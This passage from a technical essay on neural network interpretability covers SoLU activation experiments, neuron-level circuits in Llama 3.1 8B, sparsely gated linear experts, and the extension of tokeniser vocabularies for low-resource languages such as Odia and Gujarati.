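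There is good reason to expect less from a symmetry between languages than from rotation. Later layers can use a curve in the same way after it is turned by 36 degrees, but they have to treat "die" differently in German, where it means "the", and in Dutch, where it means "that" or "who". The symmetry may hold for the weights coming into these neurons but fail for the ones going out. Changing the language of a passage also changes the number and order of its words, whereas rotating a picture keeps its parts in the same arrangement.

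Better candidates exist for small parts of the vocabulary or for layout. Months form a cycle, and Haiku's character-count features resemble one another at successive positions in a line, though later ones cover wider ranges of counts. These families are useful where they occur, but they don't cover the many arbitrary word pairings that early layers have to learn.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

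The curve detectors made single neurons look like natural units of study. Language models have fewer neurons of that kind, which is why Elhage and colleagues changed the nonlinear function in the MLP. The replacement is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron much more active than the others in its layer and close to 0 for a weak one. A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than a feature on one neuron. In a layer of four neurons, for example, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out nearly unchanged, while each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter.

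To measure the effect, they compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from one layer to 64, using 60 random neurons from each model, or 600 in all. For each neuron, raters from the team read about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest responses.

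| Models | Ordinary: rated interpretable | SoLU: rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model, the difference is 25 neurons to 20, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that bigger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, but they don't know the cause.

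They later became more pessimistic about the measure, because further experiments suggested that a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to its weaker ones, especially in networks designed to do well on the test. By contrast, *Curve Detectors* covers both weak and strong responses.

SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the performance, probably because it magnified the faint, spread-out features that SoLU had suppressed. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that far more of its weak responses were to unrelated text after the normalisation step than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU partly hid the superposition instead of removing it. A researcher who looked only at the tidy neurons could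 wrongly conclude that they represented all the model's features.

Sparse autoencoders became the usual alternative to neurons. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each candidate circuit C by

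$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity, and ∅ is the model with everything fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1, and removing it from the model should bring the score down to 0.

About 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both tests, roughly matching sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

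Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fall into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of 50 such questions with the state instead of its capital. The group labels are only approximate, though. A first-layer neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description.

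These results show that few neurons matter for a given task, which is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one meaning. The three neurons that jointly identify "social security" could all belong to a small circuit and still respond to hundreds of other phrases. The connections are also far from sparse, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of them to pass 80 per cent faithfulness on the verb task. The curve circuit had a similar number of weights, but its family structure made them possible to explain, and the verb circuit has no known equivalent structure.

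Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, returned to the idea of redesigning the network. Schug's layer has a huge pool of neurons with no nonlinear function of their own. For each token, a selector picks eight neurons from each of several pools and gives each a weight g, so that one pool computes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z)$$

where z is the layer's input. Once the selection is known, the layer is purely linear, which removes one of the obstacles to multiplying weights together. Models with this layer predicted text at least as well as standard designs trained with the same amount of computation. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made them worse.

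To interpret the model, Schug compared which neurons the selector chose for different tokens in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The selector chose similar sets of neurons for characters' names, and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But the tokens with the most similar sets to "wore" had no apparent connection with it. The study compared combinations of neurons, so it doesn't show that individual neurons are meaningful. The result also needs repeating in larger models, since the benefit of SoLU shrank in the largest model.

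### From early layers to late ones

Success with edge filters encouraged researchers to expect clear features throughout a network. This expectation was partly justified, because each layer of InceptionV1 builds on the one before. Someone who understands the early detectors can use the weights to work out what the next layer detects, and continue from there. Olah and colleagues did this from Gabor filters to curves. They then proposed that networks in general contain understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that both recur across models.

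The objection is that researchers chose early layers because they are easy to study, so findings there are weak evidence about later layers. Olah's own estimates support this. If the team understood 80 per cent of the 1,056 early neurons and 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons overall, it understood only about 24 per cent of those beyond the fifth layer.

In language models, the argument lacks its starting point, because early layers are often hard to interpret. The first MLP layer was among the hardest to understand until Elhage and colleagues changed the architecture, and sparse autoencoder features are often least repeatable in early layers. Later layers also depend less strictly on the layers just before them, because a late neuron can read the embedding directly from the residual stream. Researchers can still learn what a late neuron does without first explaining the layers below it.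 Arora and colleagues established the role of the "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23 of a 32-layer model, by changing it. Testing a layer directly is better evidence of whether it can be understood than extrapolating from earlier layers.

### Putting early layers to use

Findings about early language-model layers have practical uses that draw little on vision research. One is Busigin and Pinter's probe, which detects words that a model has failed to assemble. A more developed example involves languages that tokenisers handle badly. Mehta and colleagues found that the tokeniser of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. For Hindi, it uses more than four times as many tokens as for English. Since companies charge by the token and models process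 text token by token, speakers of these languages pay more and wait longer.

Researchers usually address this by adding common words to the tokeniser's list and giving each new token a starting embedding, often the average of its fragments' embeddings. Mehta and colleagues built on Kaplan and colleagues' method, which adds words that the model can already rebuild from fragments. The method takes the residual stream vector at the word's last fragment, from the first layer where the model can repeat the word, and converts it into an embedding. A short round of training then adjusts the embeddings. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, models that started from these embeddings scored about 20 percentage points higher on test tasks than models that started from the standard ones.

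Even when the starting embeddings were simple averages, adding words the model could rebuild balanced accuracy and token savings better than adding the most frequent sequences.

A small sample of text contains a limited number of whole words, which limits the savings. Mehta and colleagues therefore developed FragMend, which extends the method to partial words such as "Lay" in "Layla". FragMend added two to three times as many tokens and made the encoding of languages such as Burmese up to three times as efficient, with only minor losses in accuracy compared with the whole-word method.

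A partial word can occur in many different words, so FragMend has to choose among several vectors. Taking the vector from the earliest successful layer usually worked better than averaging them. In one comparison, it raised reading-comprehension scores from 50.1 to 55.0 per cent in Gujarati and from 44.7 to 49.0 per cent in Odia, but made no difference in Amharic. Excluding partial words shorter than three characters helped more, raising the Gujarati score to 68.2 per cent.

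FragMend depends on how well the model has already learned the language. It did poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, probably because the model's representations of their words are weak. In languages with Latin scripts, averaging the fragments' embeddings worked best. FragMend's advantage over averaging was also modest in two smaller models.
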